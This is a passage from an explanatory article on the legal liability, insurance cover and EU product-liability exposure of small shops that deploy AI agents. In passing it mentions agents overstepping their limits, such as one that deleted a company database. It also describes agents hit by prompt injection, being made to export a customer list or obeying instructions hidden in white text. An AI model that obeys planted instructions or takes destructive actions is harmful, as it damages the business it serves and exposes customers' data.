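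Clients sometimes sue their security providers. In 2015 the casino operator Affinity Gaming sued Trustwave, a security company it had hired to investigate a theft of card data. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had declared the breach contained while intruders were still active, and that a second company, Mandiant, later found them. Trustwave disputed the allegations. Without the second investigation, Affinity might never have known it had grounds to sue, and few small businesses will pay for one.

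The shop's position is even weaker when it relies on a report that its vendor bought. In the leading American case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies. A lender relied on one and lost its money. New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable to the lender for carelessness, because one mistake could otherwise expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. New York still requires something close to a direct relationship between the accountant and the person relying on the report. Many other states extend the duty of care to a limited group that the accountant knew would receive the report.

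A SOC 2 report is restricted to named groups, typically the vendor's customers and prospective customers who know enough to understand it. A shop owner without that knowledge could fall outside those groups. Even if she is included, to recover her loss from the accountant she would have to connect it to a control that the accountant tested badly, and the accountant probably never tested whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in white text.

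Under *Ultramares*, accountants can still be sued for fraud, which can include certifying something without a genuine belief that it is true. DeepDelver alleges that accountants signed reports for Delve's customers without testing anything, which Delve denies. If the allegation were proved, an outsider would have a much stronger case than one based on a careless test.

| Checker | Contract with the shop | Usual limit | Most the shop could expect from a $50,000 loss |
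|---|---|---|---|
| Free automated checker | A licence only | No warranty or liability | Nothing |
| Consultant charging $9,000 | Yes | Often the fee | $9,000 |
| Accountant who signed the vendor's SOC 2 report | No | Duty to a limited group of readers | Usually nothing, barring fraud |
| Body that certified the vendor's agent | No | Mostly untested in court | Probably nothing |

### What a report does to the shop's own case

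A review can still affect how much the shop has to pay. When a customer sues for negligence, the court asks whether the shop took reasonable care, and a recent review is some evidence that it did. Connecticut's pilot will make this explicit for certain lawsuits. But the review has to be relevant to the harm, so a clean scan of the courier-label skill would hardly help a shop whose agent invented a returns policy.

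Ignoring a warning would probably count against the owner. Suppose a consultant reports in March that the refund agent has an administrator key, the owner does nothing, and in June someone uses prompt injection to make the agent export the customer list. She can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If replacing the key takes two hours at $50 an hour and removes a 3% chance of a $50,000 loss, an owner who doesn't replace it is negligent under this test, because the replacement would cost $100 and prevent $1,500 of expected harm.

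Ignoring the warning would also weaken her claims against others. If a court blamed the shop for 60% of a $50,000 loss and a careless platform for 40%, the platform's share would be $20,000 before its cap applied.

False alarms complicate this. A scanner at its most sensitive setting produces a written list of mostly wrong warnings, and an opposing lawyer will quote the one that was right. The owner can protect herself somewhat by noting why she dismissed each serious warning. A short note such as "this skill needs the courier key to print labels" shows that someone considered the problem. If she has no time for this, a checker that raises fewer alerts would be better than one whose output she never reads.

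She also can't count on keeping a bad report private. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach to the customers suing it, although a law firm had helped commission the report. But refusing to have an agent checked, to avoid a record of its faults, is a poor strategy, because lawyers increasingly expect courts to treat harm by agents as foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that this will raise the level of protection expected of firms that use agents. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls.

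### What insurance covers

Many small American firms carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people, damage to their property and certain other harms, such as defamation. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for all of these harms when they arise from generative AI, and another removes it only for harms such as defamation. Each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions, so two firms with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

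If an agent told a customer to clean a pan in a way that burned her, a general liability policy might have paid for the injury in 2025, but with the broader exclusion it wouldn't. The exclusion changes little for the losses in most of the examples here. False refunds and lost sales are neither injury nor property damage, and the standard policy doesn't treat electronic data as property, so it wouldn't have paid for a deleted database before 2026 either.

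Other policies may fit better, though each has gaps:

- **Cyber insurance** often pays to restore data and notify customers after an attack. An agent that deletes a database by mistake, as at SaaStr, may not count as an attack.
- **Crime insurance** may cover payments that result from deception, often up to a low limit. Much of the wording assumes that the fraudster deceived an employee, and an insurer could argue that an agent isn't one.
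- **Errors and omissions insurance** is the closest match for bad advice, but a shop that sells pans seldom buys it. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a very broad AI exclusion for this kind of policy, which could also affect consultants who review agents.

Some insurers now write policies specifically for AI. Armilla, which works with insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, launched one in 2025 that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. If the shop's agent answered 95% of questions about the shop's policies correctly in the assessment and its accuracy later fell to 85%, the shop may have a claim. A single wrong answer from an agent that is still 95% accurate might not qualify, so this kind of policy might not have covered Air Canada's loss. AIUC bases its policies on attack tests instead. An owner choosing between the two would need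 to decide whether mistakes or attacks worry her more.

Applications for cyber insurance already work as a simple check of a firm's security. Insurers commonly ask small firms whether they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), keep separate backups, install updates and confirm changes to payment details by phone. Questions about AI are newer and vary more between insurers. For a refund agent, useful questions would cover its payment limits, its keys and any attack tests.

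A firm can lose its cover if it gives wrong answers on an insurance application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication but used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. An owner who writes that her agent has "limited access", unaware that it has an administrator key, could face a similar dispute.

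### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, it was often unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

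Several provisions suit agents well. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arrives in a later update, if it controls the update. It is no less liable if a third party, such as someone sending hostile emails, exploits the defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively hard to prove. Contracts can't limit this liability, so a cap at twelve months' fees would not bind an injured consumer.

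Only individuals can claim, however, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A customer suffers burns | Yes |
| An assistant on a home computer deletes family photos | Yes, for the cost of recovering or restoring them |
| A customer's address leaks | No, a privacy violation alone isn't enough |
| A customer pays full fare because of a chatbot's mistake | No, this is purely a financial loss |
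| A freelancer loses client files from a laptop she also uses at home | No, the directive excludes data used for work |
| A shop loses its order database, false refunds or sales | No |

So the directive would not have helped Moffatt, SaaStr or PocketOS. It could even add to a small firm's obligations. A kitchen shop that gives customers in the EU a cooking assistant under its own brand may count as the manufacturer, even if another company wrote the software. The shop could then owe an injured customer the full amount and have to recover the money from a supplier, whose contract may still cap how much the shop can recover.
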